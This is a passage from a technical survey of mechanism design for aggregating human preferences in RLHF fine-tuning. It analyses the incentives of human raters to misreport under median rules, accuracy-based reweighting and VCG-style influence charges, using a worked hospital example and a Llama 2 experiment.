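3. It picks one plausible set of weights for every rater and takes the median separately for each feature. Repeating this for all possible picks gives a collection of plausible medians.
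4. It scores each possible model by the lowest value that any of those medians gives it, and chooses the model with the highest score.

Suppose the three raters again have weights −1, −0.2 and 0.6, and the model's level of detail can run from −1 to 1. Each rater's value for a level is their weight times that level. If the labels determine each weight to within 0.1, the plausible medians run from −0.3 to −0.1. These are all negative, so the method sets the level to −1. If the labels determine the weights only to within 0.3, the plausible medians run from −0.5 to 0.1. Moving the level in either direction from 0 could then turn out badly, so the method leaves it at 0.

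That caution gives the second rater a reason to exaggerate. If he labels as though his weight were −1, the plausible medians run from −1.3 to −0.7, and the method sets the level to −1, which raises his value from 0 to 0.2. The method is therefore only approximately strategyproof. It would be exactly strategyproof if the developer could observe everyone's reported weights directly.

Theorem 4.1 limits what rater $i$ can gain in this way. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

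$$\text{gain} \le C\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The small number $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails, and $C$ is a constant. The coverage coefficient $\kappa_i$ measures how poorly rater $i$'s pairs prepare the developer for the models that training might produce:

$$\kappa_i = \max_\pi \sqrt{z_\pi^\top\,\Sigma_i^{-1} z_\pi}.$$

Here $z_\pi$ lists the average level of each feature in the answers of model $\pi$, and the matrix $\Sigma_i$ records how much the two answers in rater $i$'s pairs differed, feature by feature and in combination. $\kappa_i$ is large if some possible model relies heavily on a feature that hardly differed between the two answers in each pair. The rater can't influence $\kappa_i$, because it depends on the pairs and not on the labels.

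The theorem has to cover every possible model because a misreport could lead to any of them. If each feature varies independently by about one unit in the pairs and can range from −1 to 1 in the model, $\kappa_i$ is about $\sqrt d$, and the bound is roughly $C d/\sqrt n$. With 20 features and 10,000 labels per rater, the bound is about $0.2\,C$. Halving the bound requires four times as many labels per rater.

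The constant may be large because it contains the factor $2 + e^{R} + e^{-R}$, where $R$ is the largest reward an answer can have. The factor is about 5 when $R$ is 1 and about 150 when $R$ is 5. If a rater nearly always picks the same answer in a pair, the labels give little information about how strong the preference is.

### What the median does to welfare

Theorem 4.2 gives a limit on the welfare lost, measured as an average per rater. If all raters are honest, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

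$$\text{loss} \le C_1\sqrt{\frac{d\log(k/\delta)}{k}} + C_2\,k\,\kappa^*\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The number $\kappa^*$ is a coverage coefficient for the best model only, computed for the rater whose pairs cover that model least well. The term with $n$ comes from estimation error and has a factor of $k$, so when the number of raters doubles, each must supply about four times as many labels to keep the term from growing.

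The other term is supposed to cover the difference between the median and the mean, and it shrinks as the number of raters grows. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that their method approaches the best model as raters and labels increase. But this conclusion relies on a lemma in the preprint that the median of many independently drawn weights is close to their mean, and the lemma is false for skewed populations. Suppose 60% of raters have a weight of −0.1 on some feature and 40% have a weight of 0.6. The mean is 0.18, so the best model sets the feature to 1. With many raters the median is −0.1, so the method sets the feature to −1. The resulting loss averages 0.36 per rater, and recruiting more raters from the same population doesn't reduce it.

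The convergence claim therefore holds only if the population's median and mean are equal, as in a symmetric population. The claim also appears in the published abstract, where the only stated assumptions are about coverage. Preferences are likely to be skewed in practice, for example when a small group of patients depends on a kind of answer that most users find slightly annoying.

Under Kleine Buening and colleagues' method, a rater may overstate the size of a weight but has no reason to change its sign. This exaggeration can still settle a doubtful sign the wrong way, although they also argue that it is harmless because it only helps to settle such signs. Suppose three raters have true weights of −0.1, −0.1 and 0.6, with a margin of 0.3 on each. If they label honestly, the method leaves the feature at 0. If the first two label as though their weights were −1, the method sets the feature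 to −1, and the total value falls from 0 to −0.4.

### Whether a model's features can be set independently

The method avoids the $1/k$ bound by restricting which models are possible. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the achievable average feature levels form a hyperrectangle, a box with one dimension for each feature, so a developer can move any feature anywhere in its range without changing the others. The best model then sets each feature to its maximum if its weight is positive and to its minimum if its weight is negative.

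If features are linked, a rater can misreport one to influence another. In the earlier example, the blunt answer has features (3/4, 0) and the mixed answer has (1/2, 1/2), where the first number is for clear instructions and the second is for discussion of uncertainty. A general practitioner now joins the two specialists, and the hospital knows everyone's reported weights exactly.

| | True weights | Value of mixed answer | Value of blunt answer |
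|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency physician | (1, 0.4) | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Oncologist | (0.6, 1) | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| General practitioner | (0.7, 0.2) | 0.45 | 0.525 |
| Median, all honest | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.55 | 0.525 |
| Median, emergency physician reports (1, 0) | (0.7, 0.2) | 0.45 | 0.525 |

With honest reports, the median weights lead to the mixed answer. The emergency physician values discussion of uncertainty a little, but if she claims not to value it at all, the median weights lead to the blunt answer, which has more of the clear instructions she wants. She gains 0.05, while the total for all three falls from 1.95 to 1.725. If the hospital could have had full clarity and full discussion of uncertainty in the same answer, the median weights on both features would have been positive whatever she reported, and she would have had nothing to gain by misreporting.

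Features of language are rarely that independent. A very short answer can't set out every option, and an answer that hedges each claim can't also sound decisive. Averaging over all prompts, as the assumption does, doesn't help much, because a model can only reach the maximum average on both features by reaching both maximums on nearly every prompt. Some conflicts may be easier to remove. Rawat describes the "alignment tax", a warning that training for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty can reduce other capabilities, and regards the evidence for it as specific to particular training recipes rather than a fundamental limit. Better training could therefore make some pairs of features more independent, but probably not brevity and completeness.

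A developer could look for a small set of features that come closer to forming a box, such as tone, formatting and the use of examples. Raters who care about anything else could not then express that preference.

The method also leaves out the usual KL penalty. With the penalty, the model responds to the size of the median weight as well as its sign. Suppose three raters have weights of −1, 0.3 and 0.8 on detail, the initial model writes concise (−1) and detailed (+1) answers equally often, and $\lambda = 1$. The median is 0.3, so the trained model writes detailed answers 65% of the time. If the middle rater reports 5 instead, the median becomes 0.8 and the share rises to 83%, which he prefers. A median of weights is therefore no longer strategyproof once training includes a KL penalty, even if the features are perfectly independent.

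*Algorithmic Impact* doesn't need independent features because it uses voting by issues, which holds a separate vote on each question that a deployed model will face. Each question is a choice between two options, and a rater's weights determine which one the rater would choose. Because a vote affects only its own question, and a rater's total value is a sum over questions, nobody gains from voting for the option they like less. The paper also shows that a single model can reproduce the average effect of a random dictatorship, so the developer wouldn't have to let one randomly chosen rater determine the whole model.

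This requires instead that the model can choose between only two options at a time, whereas a language model can write any number of answers to a prompt. The votes also discard how strongly raters prefer an option, as the median does.

### Reweighting raters by their accuracy

If raters give feedback repeatedly, a developer can use their past reports to decide how much influence each rater has later. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) studies $N$ raters over $T$ rounds, which might be weekly. In each round, every rater sees $m_t$ pairs of responses and reports, for each pair, a probability that the first response is better. The developer trains on a weighted average of the reports. After deployment, the developer learns from customers' experience which response in each pair was better.

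All raters start with a weight of 1. After round $t$, rater $i$'s weight becomes

$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\left(1 - \alpha\,\frac{1}{m_t}\sum_{j=1}^{m_t}\big(\hat q_{ij}^{\,t} - p_j^t\big)^2\right),$$

where $\hat q_{ij}^{\,t}$ is the reported probability for pair $j$ and $p_j^t$ is 1 if the first response turned out better and 0 otherwise. The step size $\alpha$ controls how quickly inaccurate raters lose weight. All weights fall over time, but only their relative sizes matter.

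The squared error makes honesty optimal for a rater who wants a high weight. If a rater believes that the probability is $q$ and reports $\hat q$, the expected squared error is

$$(\hat q-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $\hat q=q$. A rater who believes 0.7 expects an error of 0.21 from reporting 0.7 and 0.30 from reporting 1.

Hao and Duan measure performance by regret, the total squared error of the combined reports minus that of the most accurate single rater, whom the developer can identify only in hindsight. With plain averaging, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$. Suppose one of five raters is always right and certain, while the other four always report one half. The average gives the correct response a probability of 0.6, a squared error of 0.16. The certain rater has no error, so regret rises by 0.16 every round. With reweighting, regret grows no faster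 than $\sqrt T$, so average regret per round approaches zero.

This can take a long time. The proof bounds total regret at $3\sqrt{(T\ln N)/2}$, which allows an average of 0.37 per round for five raters over a year of weekly rounds. Always reporting one half would keep average regret at or below 0.25, so the guarantee is uninformative over that period. Hao and Duan's 2024 simulations did better than the bound, but they used random synthetic data for both the raters' preferences and the correct responses.

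Kleine Buening and colleagues object that raters in this model care about their influence on the estimate, while real strategic raters care about the final language model. Hao and Duan define a rater's payoff as the sum of her weights over all rounds, so she gains from having influence but not from using it to change the language model. An emergency physician who wants short answers would misreport to push the language model toward them, most obviously in the last round, when she has no future weight to protect.

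A rater can also exaggerate in earlier rounds without losing much weight. For five raters and 500 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets $\alpha$ at about 0.05. A rater who believes 0.7 and reports 1 then expects to lose only about 0.5% of her weight compared with reporting honestly. If she does this in every round, she ends up with about 9% of the weight she would have had if she had reported honestly, so the mechanism penalises constant exaggeration far more than a few well-chosen lies.

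Another problem is that the method treats a preference as a forecast. Suppose customers prefer the short response 80% of the time, while an oncologist would pick it only 30% of the time. If she knows what customers like, she maximises her weight by reporting 0.8. Reporting her own 0.3 would raise her expected error from 0.16 to 0.41. The method therefore penalises her for honestly reporting a minority view. In Coyne's terms, it suits raters who provide evidence about some fact, but fails for raters whose own preferences are supposed to have authority.

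### When there is a correct answer to check

*Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) applies the same update to questions with checkable answers. A navigation app might ask drivers whether a road is congested and later check their reports against sensors in the road surface. This makes the assumption of an observable truth much more plausible, but it excludes disputes about taste.

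The later paper also analyses checks that can give the wrong result. If this happens with probability at most $\varepsilon$, a worker's best report differs from the honest one by at most $\varepsilon$, and the average regret rises by at most $2\varepsilon$. Regret still grows no faster than $\sqrt T$ when the platform hears from only one worker per round, chosen with a probability that depends on past accuracy. In a simulation with five workers and full feedback, the most accurate worker held over 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds, although that worker's errors were at most 0.1 and everyone else's were at least 0.45.

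Hao and Duan are inconsistent about the median. In 2024 they called it untruthful because the raters in their model wanted the rule to select their own report, and so would all settle on the same arbitrary number. In 2026 they acknowledge Moulin's result, and their lemma on the median concerns only its regret, which stays high because the rule never comes to rely on the most accurate rater. But their conclusion lists the median among the untruthful methods.

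They also prove that Hedge, a standard way of reweighting forecasters, is not truthful. Hedge multiplies each forecaster's weight by $e^{-\eta\,\times\,\text{error}}$ instead of $1-\alpha\times\text{error}$, which gives forecasters a small incentive to exaggerate. With five workers, 20 rounds and the step size from Hao and Duan's formula, a worker who believes 0.7 does best by reporting about 0.72. The best report is even closer to 0.7 if each round averages over many prompts.

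This makes one of their experimental results puzzling. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to judge whether radio channels were busy, using 20 rounds of 20,000 training examples. Their mechanism corrected more of the original model's mistakes than any alternative, and they attribute Hedge's poor performance to untruthful reports. A shift from 0.70 to 0.72 could hardly explain that. Also, the "workers" were radio receivers with different noise levels, so the experiment tests ways of combining reports and provides no evidence about how people respond to incentives.

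The 2026 paper says workers want "influence or payment", and its weight can represent either. This makes the claim that the mechanism works without money less clear. If the weight determines a worker's pay, the platform is paying a quality bonus for accurate reports, and a worker who also cares about the outcome still has a reason to misreport.

### What the hospital can choose from

None of these methods gives the two departments a good way to settle a disagreement about taste. Questions of taste have no correct answer to check reports against, so accuracy weights don't apply. A median needs at least three reports to have a middle one. With only two departments, the hospital would have to decide in advance which side wins on each disputed feature, or leave the feature as it was in the initial model. The departments would then have no reason to lie, because their reports would have no effect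 on the features they disagree about.

The hospital could accept lower welfare and draw lots, or it could restrict the model to a few choices and settle each one separately. If it wants strong preferences to outweigh weak ones across the full range of answers, it must make a department give something up when it claims a strong preference. It can do this with money, through an influence charge that makes each department pay for the loss its report causes the other.

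## Charging each group for the effect of its report on the others

The emergency department gained 0.122 from its polarised report, while the oncologists lost 0.226. If the hospital charges the department for the oncologists' loss, the charge exceeds what the department gains by misreporting.

The hospital charges every department for the difference that the department's report makes to everyone else's part of the objective, so it doesn't need to know who is lying. Economists worked out charges of this kind for auctions and public projects decades before people began fine-tuning language models.

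### From auctions to affine maximizers

In 1961 William Vickrey analysed sealed-bid auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. If the bids for a painting are 10 and 7, the winner pays 7, which is what the painting was worth to the person who would otherwise have got it. A bidder's own bid affects whether they win but not the price they pay if they do, so nobody gains by bidding more or less than the painting is worth to them.

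Edward Clarke in 1971 and Theodore Groves in 1973 extended the idea to other collective decisions, such as whether to build a park. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism chooses the option with the highest total reported value and charges each person for the value that the others lose because of that person's report. Two departments that share a language model also face a collective decision, because neither can have its own version.

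Kevin Roberts showed in 1979 how far such payments can reach. Mishra and Sen (2010), in *Roberts' Theorem with Neutrality*, present his theorem as the counterpart, in a world with money, of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. Roberts assumed at least three options, each of which the rule picks for some set of reports, and people who may value the options at any numbers whatever. If payments can make a rule strategyproof under these assumptions, the rule must pick the option $a$ that maximises

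$$\sum_i k_i\,v_i(a) - \kappa(a).$$

Each $k_i$ is a fixed weight on one person's value, and $\kappa(a)$ is an adjustment for option $a$ that doesn't depend on the reports. Economists call such a rule an affine maximizer. Payments can make it strategyproof for any non-negative weights that aren't all zero, whereas the only strategyproof rules without payments were dictatorships, which correspond to putting all the weight on one person.

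The welfare-maximising training rule has this form: the options are the possible models, every group's total value has the same weight, and the handicap is the regularisation penalty. Ordinary VCG has no handicap because it counts only what the participants value. No group in the RLHF Game values staying close to the initial model, so Sun and colleagues use the generalised charge, which includes the penalty.

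If the charge left out the penalty, the incentive to misreport would return. The emergency department's payoff would then be the two departments' combined value minus a constant, but the training rule maximises the combined value minus the penalty. In the A, B, C example, the department could report (1, 1, 0) to get more of B, which both departments like fairly well. This would raise its payoff after the charge from 0.381 to 0.446 but lower regularised welfare from 1.291 to 1.237.

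Roberts's theorem applies only when values have no limits, so it does not prove that a provider must add up values. Mishra and Sen reproduce an example with two people and three options, a, b and c, each worth between 0 and 1 to each person. The rule picks the option with the highest total after deducting 1.5 from a's, with one exception. It always picks c when the first person prefers c to b by at least 0.5 and the second prefers b to c by at least 0.5, even if b has the larger total. Payments can make honesty each person's best strategy whatever the other reports, yet the rule isn't an affine maximizer. Rewards in the RLHF Game also lie between 0 and 1, so similar exceptions may exist there. Mishra and Sen prove that the exceptions disappear if a rule treats all options alike, but regularised training does not, because it favours models close to the initial one.

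### The charge and why it makes honesty dominant

Write $W_{-i}(\pi)$ for everyone else's part of the objective, calculated from their reports:

$$W_{-i}(\pi) = \sum_{j\neq i} w_j v_j(\pi) - D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{init}).$$

Let $\pi^*$ be the model that the provider trains on all the reports, and $\pi_{-i}$ the one it would train if group $i$ were absent. The influence charge is

$$p_i = W_{-i}(\pi_{-i}) - W_{-i}(\pi^*).$$

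In words, group $i$ pays the best that the others' part could reach without it, minus what that part reaches with it.

The proof that honesty is dominant takes a few lines. Subtracting the charge from the group's true value for the model gives its payoff:

$$u_i = \big[\,w_i v_i(\pi^*) + W_{-i}(\pi^*)\,\big] - W_{-i}(\pi_{-i}).$$

Group $i$'s report cannot change the last term, because $\pi_{-i}$ depends only on the others' reports. The bracket is regularised welfare, calculated from the group's true rewards and the others' reports. So the group wants the model that maximises the bracket, and the training rule picks that model if the group reports the truth. No other report can do better, whatever the others report. The group also cannot gain by overstating its size, because the $w_i$ in the bracket is its true size.

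The bracket contains the other groups' reports, which may be false. If the oncologists misreport, the emergency department still does best by reporting honestly, but the resulting model may not maximise true welfare. It is guaranteed to do so only if every group follows its own interest and reports honestly.

The proof also assumes quasi-linear utility, meaning that a group's utility is the value it gets from the outcome minus the money it pays. *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities* (2018) extends Roberts's theorem to one class of utilities without this form. If nobody may lose by taking part and nobody may receive a subsidy, the rules that payments can make truthful are affine maximizers of what people are willing to pay. Such a rule might give a department with a generous budget more weight than a poorer one that would benefit just as much.

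### The three answers again, with charges

In the A, B, C example, the emergency department's true rewards are (1, 0.7, 0.2), the oncologists' are (0.2, 0.7, 1), and $\lambda$ is 0.2. To find the emergency department's charge, the hospital first works out which model it would train for the oncologists alone. That model would write C 81% of the time, B 18% and A 1%. It would be worth 0.934 to the oncologists and carry a penalty of 0.111, so their part of the objective would be 0.824 (calculated before rounding).

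When both departments report honestly, the actual model is worth 0.658 to the oncologists. Subtracting the penalty of 0.025 brings their part to only 0.633. The emergency department pays the difference of 0.191. It also values the model at 0.658, so it keeps 0.467 after the payment.

If the department reports (1, 0, 0), the model is worth 0.780 to it, a gain of 0.122. But the oncologists' part drops to 0.365, so the charge rises to 0.459 and the department keeps 0.321. Its overall loss of 0.146 equals the fall in regularised welfare.

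| Emergency reports (oncology honest) | Value | Charge | Emergency keeps | Regularised welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.7, 0.2), the truth | 0.658 | 0.191 | 0.467 | 1.291 |
| (1, 0.7, 0) | 0.728 | 0.272 | 0.456 | 1.280 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0.709 | 0.295 | 0.414 | 1.237 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.780 | 0.459 | 0.321 | 1.145 |
| The truth, but a size of 2 instead of 1 | 0.879 | 0.504 | 0.375 | 1.198 |

In every row, the department keeps regularised welfare minus 0.824. It can't affect the 0.824, so it does best by making regularised welfare as high as possible. The second row is the misreport that beat honesty against every possible opponent when there were no charges. It still raises the department's value by 0.071, but it also raises the charge by 0.082.

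Honesty is still the emergency department's best choice if the oncologists polarise their own report to (0, 0, 1). The department then keeps 0.272 by telling the truth, compared with 0.247 from reporting (1, 0.7, 0), 0.239 from (1, 0, 0) and 0.184 from (1, 1, 0). The physicians no longer have to guess how the oncologists will rate B.

### Who pays, and how much

Sun and colleagues prove that a truthful group's payoff is never negative, and their proof also gives a stronger bound. If the provider trained $\pi_{-i}$ even though group $i$ had taken part, the bracket in the group's payoff would be $w_i v_i(\pi_{-i}) + W_{-i}(\pi_{-i})$. The model the provider really trains makes the bracket at least this large, so the group's payoff is at least $w_i v_i(\pi_{-i})$, the value to it of a model trained without its views. For the emergency department, this bound is 0.302 and the payoff is 0.467.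 An honest department is therefore never worse off taking part than staying out and using the others' model for free.

But the guarantee does not ensure that each department does better than it would with the initial model. The initial model was worth 0.633 to each department, and each keeps only 0.467 after fine-tuning and paying. Both would prefer no fine-tuning unless some of the money came back to them or paid for something they would otherwise have had to fund. Sun and colleagues present the payments as a way of sharing the training cost, which makes this result less strange, but the formula does not tie the total payment to that cost.

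The charges are also never negative, because $\pi_{-i}$ is by definition the best model for the others' part and the real model can at most equal it. The provider therefore never pays a group for its report. A group that values all answers equally pays nothing, since its report leaves the model unchanged. Groups that agree can still pay a little. If both departments had rewards of (1, 0.7, 0.2), each would pay 0.019, because each one's report moves the model further from the initial one than the other's values alone would justify.

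### Why other truthful charges look almost the same

Sun and colleagues show that a provider has little room to find a gentler payment rule that also makes honesty a dominant strategy. If the training rule is continuous, any two payment rules that make honesty dominant can differ, for each group, only by an amount that depends on the other groups' reports and the initial model.

To see why, suppose the oncologists' report is fixed and two reports by the emergency department lead to the same model. The hospital must charge the same for both, or the department would always send the cheaper one. If two reports lead to slightly different models, a department for which either report is true must not prefer to send the other. This leaves only a narrow range for the difference between the charges, and the range shrinks to zero as the reports get closer together. Moving in small steps from any reward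 model to any other therefore determines the difference between their charges exactly.

This argument relies on small steps, but group sizes are whole numbers, with nothing between 10 and 11. Sun and colleagues connect the charges for the two sizes by considering a group that values all answers equally. Its report leads to the same model at either size, so its charge must also be the same. The argument requires a continuous rule, where a small change in the summed rewards changes the model only slightly. Sun and colleagues prove that the rule is continuous with the KL and $\chi^2$ penalties.

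The hospital could therefore give the emergency department a rebate based on what the oncologists report, but not one based on the department's own report. If the hospital also refuses to pay anybody, the influence charge is the lowest it can set. This is because a department that reports equal rewards for everything has an influence charge of zero, so any amount added to the charge would be its whole payment and can't be negative.

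The extra amount can't always be large either if truthful groups must never end with a net loss. Suppose a group cares only about an answer that the initial model almost never gives. Even after training, the model may be worth almost nothing to that group, in which case paying more than the influence charge would leave it with a net loss.

### When the reported rewards contain errors

Reward models are estimates, so the provider may train on rewards that differ slightly from those a group meant to report. Sun and colleagues prove that if every reward is off by at most $\varepsilon$, a group of size $w_i$ can gain at most $2w_i\varepsilon$ by misreporting.

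With errors of that size, the estimated value of any model to the group is off by at most $w_i\varepsilon$. The estimate can be too low by that amount for a model the group would have preferred and too high by the same amount for the model it gets, so an honest group can lose up to $2w_i\varepsilon$. Errors in the other groups' rewards don't raise this limit, because the proof assumes that those errors are independent of what this group reports.

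With errors of up to 0.01, a department of size 1 could gain at most 0.02, which is probably too little to be worth the effort of finding the right misreport. With errors of up to 0.1, the limit is 0.2, which is more than the department gained from polarising its report when there was no charge. In the theorem, $\varepsilon$ must also bound the error on every possible answer, including answers no rater has seen. A reward model that is accurate for ordinary answers but far off for strange ones would therefore have a large $\varepsilon$.

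In the RLHF Game, each group reports a complete reward model. Sun and colleagues leave to later work the case where groups report only their preferences between pairs of answers. In *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism*, Landolt, Maddux and colleagues (2025) calculate charges from pairwise comparisons, but for allocating resources rather than training language models. Their main example is a grid operator that wants households to shift some of their electricity use. A household would struggle to put a price on doing its laundry at night, but it can say which of two schedules it prefers.

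The operator asks each household for $K$ comparisons and fits the Bradley-Terry model to them, assuming that costs are a weighted sum of $d$ known features. It then chooses the allocation with the lowest estimated total cost and pays each household the VCG amount. With high probability, a household's gain from misreporting is at most proportional to $d/\sqrt K$, up to logarithmic factors. A truthful household can have a net loss of at most the same amount.

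Landolt and colleagues keep the sum of preferences, which the Pessimistic Median of MLEs gives up, and they don't need independent features. The total cost under their method therefore approaches the true minimum as the comparisons accumulate. They test the method only in a numerical study of local electricity markets. Language models have far more features than a laundry schedule, and the number of comparisons needed grows with the square of the number of features, $d$.

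### Charging for reported probabilities

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024) ask raters for a different kind of report in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*. Each rater sees several answers to a question and divides a probability of 1 among them according to how much she likes each. The provider pools these reports into a single set of probabilities and trains the model on answers drawn from it.

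In one of their examples, without charges, a single rater can get exactly the result he wants by misreporting, no matter how many raters disagree with him. All the other raters give two answers probabilities of (0.2, 0.8), and his true opinion is (0.6, 0.4). The pooling rule takes the lowest probability that anyone gives each answer and rescales the results to add up to 1. If he reports honestly, the pooled result is (1/3, 2/3). If he reports (13/15, 2/15) instead, it is (0.6, 0.4).

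Park and colleagues measure a rater's loss by a distance $d$ between her true opinion and the pooled one. The provider chooses the pooled opinion $q^*$ that minimises the total distance to the reports $P_1, \dots, P_N$, and charges rater $i$

$$c_i = \sum_{j\neq i} d(P_j, q^*) - \min_q \sum_{j\neq i} d(P_j, q).$$

This is how much further the pooled opinion lies from the other raters' reports because rater $i$ took part. It works like the influence charge, but with losses in place of values and no regularisation penalty. By the same argument as before, honest reporting is a dominant strategy, and honest reports lead to the smallest total distance.

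Suppose an emergency physician's opinion on a short and a long answer is (0.9, 0.1) and an oncologist's is (0.1, 0.9). If the distance is the KL divergence from the pooled opinion to each report, the best pooled opinion is the plain average, (0.5, 0.5). The physician's distance is then 0.368 and she pays another 0.368, for a total loss of 0.736. If she reports (1, 0) instead, the average moves to (0.55, 0.45) and the distance from her true opinion falls to 0.293. But her charge rises to 0.453, so her total loss rises to 0.746.

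Other distances lead to other ways of pooling, and Park and colleagues match a family of pooling rules to distances that justify them. They wrongly pair the KL divergence with the geometric average. As they define it, the divergence leads to the ordinary average, as in the example. The geometric average is best only if the divergence's two arguments are swapped.

Park and colleagues don't state a guarantee that raters will want to take part. A distance is never negative, so a rater's payoff in their model is never above zero. Anyone who could avoid both the training and the model would do so. They suggest that a government could impose the charges as a tax, or that a company could build them into what it pays raters. A contractor might accept a deduction if the fee were large enough. Sun and colleagues can instead rely on groups that value the model itself.

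Honesty is also dominant only for a rater who wants the pooled opinion to match her own. If she cares about the finished model instead, she may have a reason to exaggerate even with the charge. Suppose she wants the model to write short answers 60% of the time, and the initial model does so 10% of the time. At $\lambda = 1$, training on a pooled opinion of 60% would raise the share only to 14%. The RLHF Game avoids this problem because its payoffs and charges both depend on the trained model.

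### What "payments are needed" means

The theorems of Sun and colleagues support the claim that a provider needs payments that vary with what a group reports if it wants to maximise the sum of the reported values minus the penalty and make honesty dominant for every group. Theorem 4.2 shows that without payments, honesty is strictly dominated for many groups. The uniqueness result gives a second reason under the KL and $\chi^2$ penalties, because any payments that make honesty dominant can differ from the influence charge only by an amount that stays fixed while the other groups' reports do. In the example, the influence charge is 0.191 for one report and 0.459 for another while the oncologists' report stays the same. Charging nothing for both reports would differ from the influence charge by two different amounts, so it can't make honesty dominant.

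A provider may not need payments if it gives up either maximising the sum or making honesty exactly optimal. If it gives up maximising the sum, it can let a coin toss decide between departments, or take a median where the choice has the right structure, and charge nobody. Ordinary RLHF on pairs needs no payments in the special case where each rater always picks the same side of a given pair, but *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* also proves that raters can manipulate it when their labels vary from one occasion to the next. A provider with a thousand raters could settle for honesty that is only nearly optimal.

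Payments don't prevent misreporting under every rule. Sun and colleagues note that the influence charge works only for objectives that are sums, which excludes MaxMin-RLHF, a rule that maximises the value to whoever is worst off. A small example shows that no other charge would work for that rule either.

Suppose the model must answer either X or Y, which the oncologists value at 0.5 and 0.4. If the emergency department values them at 0.45 and 0.9, the rule picks X, because the lower of the two groups' values is 0.45 for X and 0.4 for Y. If the department values them at 0.3 and 0.5, the rule picks Y, because the lower value is then 0.3 for X and 0.4 for Y. A department with the first set of values would gain 0.45 by reporting the second, so the second report must cost at least 0.45 more than the first to prevent this. But a department that really has the second set prefers Y by only 0.2,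 so it would report the first set if its honest report cost more than 0.2 extra. No charge can therefore prevent both misreports.

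## What it takes to run such charges on a real model

When the objective is a sum, influence charges make honesty a dominant strategy, but the provider has to be able to calculate them. A group's charge compares the trained model with the one the provider would have trained without that group. Exact charges for $n$ groups therefore take $n$ extra training runs, each leaving one group out. The hospital, with two departments, would need three runs instead of one, and a service with 100 client firms would need 101.

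### Cheaper ways to find the missing model

Sun and colleagues propose two shortcuts. In one, the provider searches a small set of models, rather than all possible models, for the one that suits the other groups best.

One shortcut uses the intermediate models that developers usually save during the main training run. For each group, the provider checks which saved model scores highest on everyone else's part of the objective. This takes no extra training, and the charge can't be negative because the final model is among those compared. However, the group's own report affects which models the provider saves, so reporting honestly is no longer guaranteed to be the group's best choice.

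The A, B, C example shows how using saved models can make a small lie worthwhile. Suppose the hospital's saved models fall along the path from the initial model to the final one, as if the summed rewards had gradually taken effect. If both departments are honest, the saved model that suits the oncologists best is halfway along, and the emergency department's charge is 0.006 instead of 0.191, which leaves it with 0.651. If the emergency department reports C as 0.1 instead of 0.2, every model saved along the way suits the oncologists less than the initial one does, and it keeps slightly more, 0.654. A large lie still doesn't help, because reporting (1, 0, 0) leaves the department with 0.512.

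Sun and colleagues argue that this dependence is too complex for groups to exploit in practice. That is plausible when the gain is 0.002 and a group would have to predict the course of a training run to find it.

The other shortcut is to train the leave-one-out models but stop early. If each run stops a tenth of the way through, the runs for ten groups take about as much compute as one extra full run. Honest reporting remains a dominant strategy because a group's report has no effect on a run that leaves it out. However, charges can become negative. Two departments that both have rewards of (1, 0.7, 0.2) would each owe 0.019 under exact charges. If each leave-one-out run ends 0.05 short of its best score, each charge falls by 0.05, and the hospital has to pay each department 0.031.

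No shortcut can keep every guarantee, because the exact influence charge is already the lowest that makes honest reporting a dominant strategy without ever paying a group. Sun and colleagues leave open how much efficiency the shortcuts lose, and whether anyone can prove a limit on how little computation the charges can take.

### The experiment with Llama 2

Sun and colleagues tested the charges on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in two games, each between two groups. For the first game, they fine-tuned the model as an assistant on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Group 1 wanted harmless answers and group 2 wanted humorous ones. In the second game, the model summarised Reddit posts, and the groups' reward models scored the summaries for faithfulness and quality. The group sizes were 3 and 7, 5 and 5, or 7 and 3.

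The researchers trained one model on each reward alone and then blended the two models in different proportions, a technique called Rewarded Soups, instead of fine-tuning a new model for every combination of reports. This produced a finite set of models, and the training rule picked the one with the highest score on the reported rewards and sizes. With such a set, the provider can find the leave-one-out model by searching the same scores again, without more training.

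Group 1 tried two kinds of misreport while group 2 stayed honest. It could multiply its size by a factor $\alpha$, which takes no knowledge of the other group. Or it could report

$$\tilde r_1 = \beta\, r_1 + (1-\beta)\, r_2,$$

where $\beta = 1$ is the truth and a larger $\beta$ marks answers down for pleasing the other group. For example, an answer that scores 0.5 for harmlessness and 0.9 for humour gets a report of 0.3 when $\beta = 1.5$.

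As $\alpha$ or $\beta$ rose, the model became more valuable to group 1, so both tactics would have benefited the group if the provider had charged nothing. But the charges rose too, and in every setting the model's value to group 1 minus the charge was highest when the group reported its preferences truthfully.

In the paper's appendix, Sun and colleagues use scores from earlier research to calculate numbers for games with three groups, which value helpfulness, harmlessness and humour respectively. The table shows the results for the helpfulness group, whose charge is its value minus what it keeps.

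| Group sizes | Helpfulness group's report | Value | Charge | Keeps | All groups' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | Truth | 2.66 | 2.09 | 0.57 | 3.08 |
| 3, 2, 1 | Size × 1.5 | 3.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 4, 5, 3 | Truth | 1.05 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 6.94 |
| 4, 5, 3 | Size × 2 | 3.54 | 5.37 | −1.83 | 4.68 |
| 3, 1, 4 | Truth | 0.79 | 0 | 0.79 | 5.37 |
| 3, 1, 4 | $\beta = 2$ | 2.66 | 3.70 | −1.04 | 3.54 |

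In the last game, the honest group pays nothing because the provider would have picked the same model without that group. In the middle game, a group that claims 1.5 times its true size doesn't change the result. When the provider has only a few models to choose from, a modest lie often leads to the same choice as the truth.

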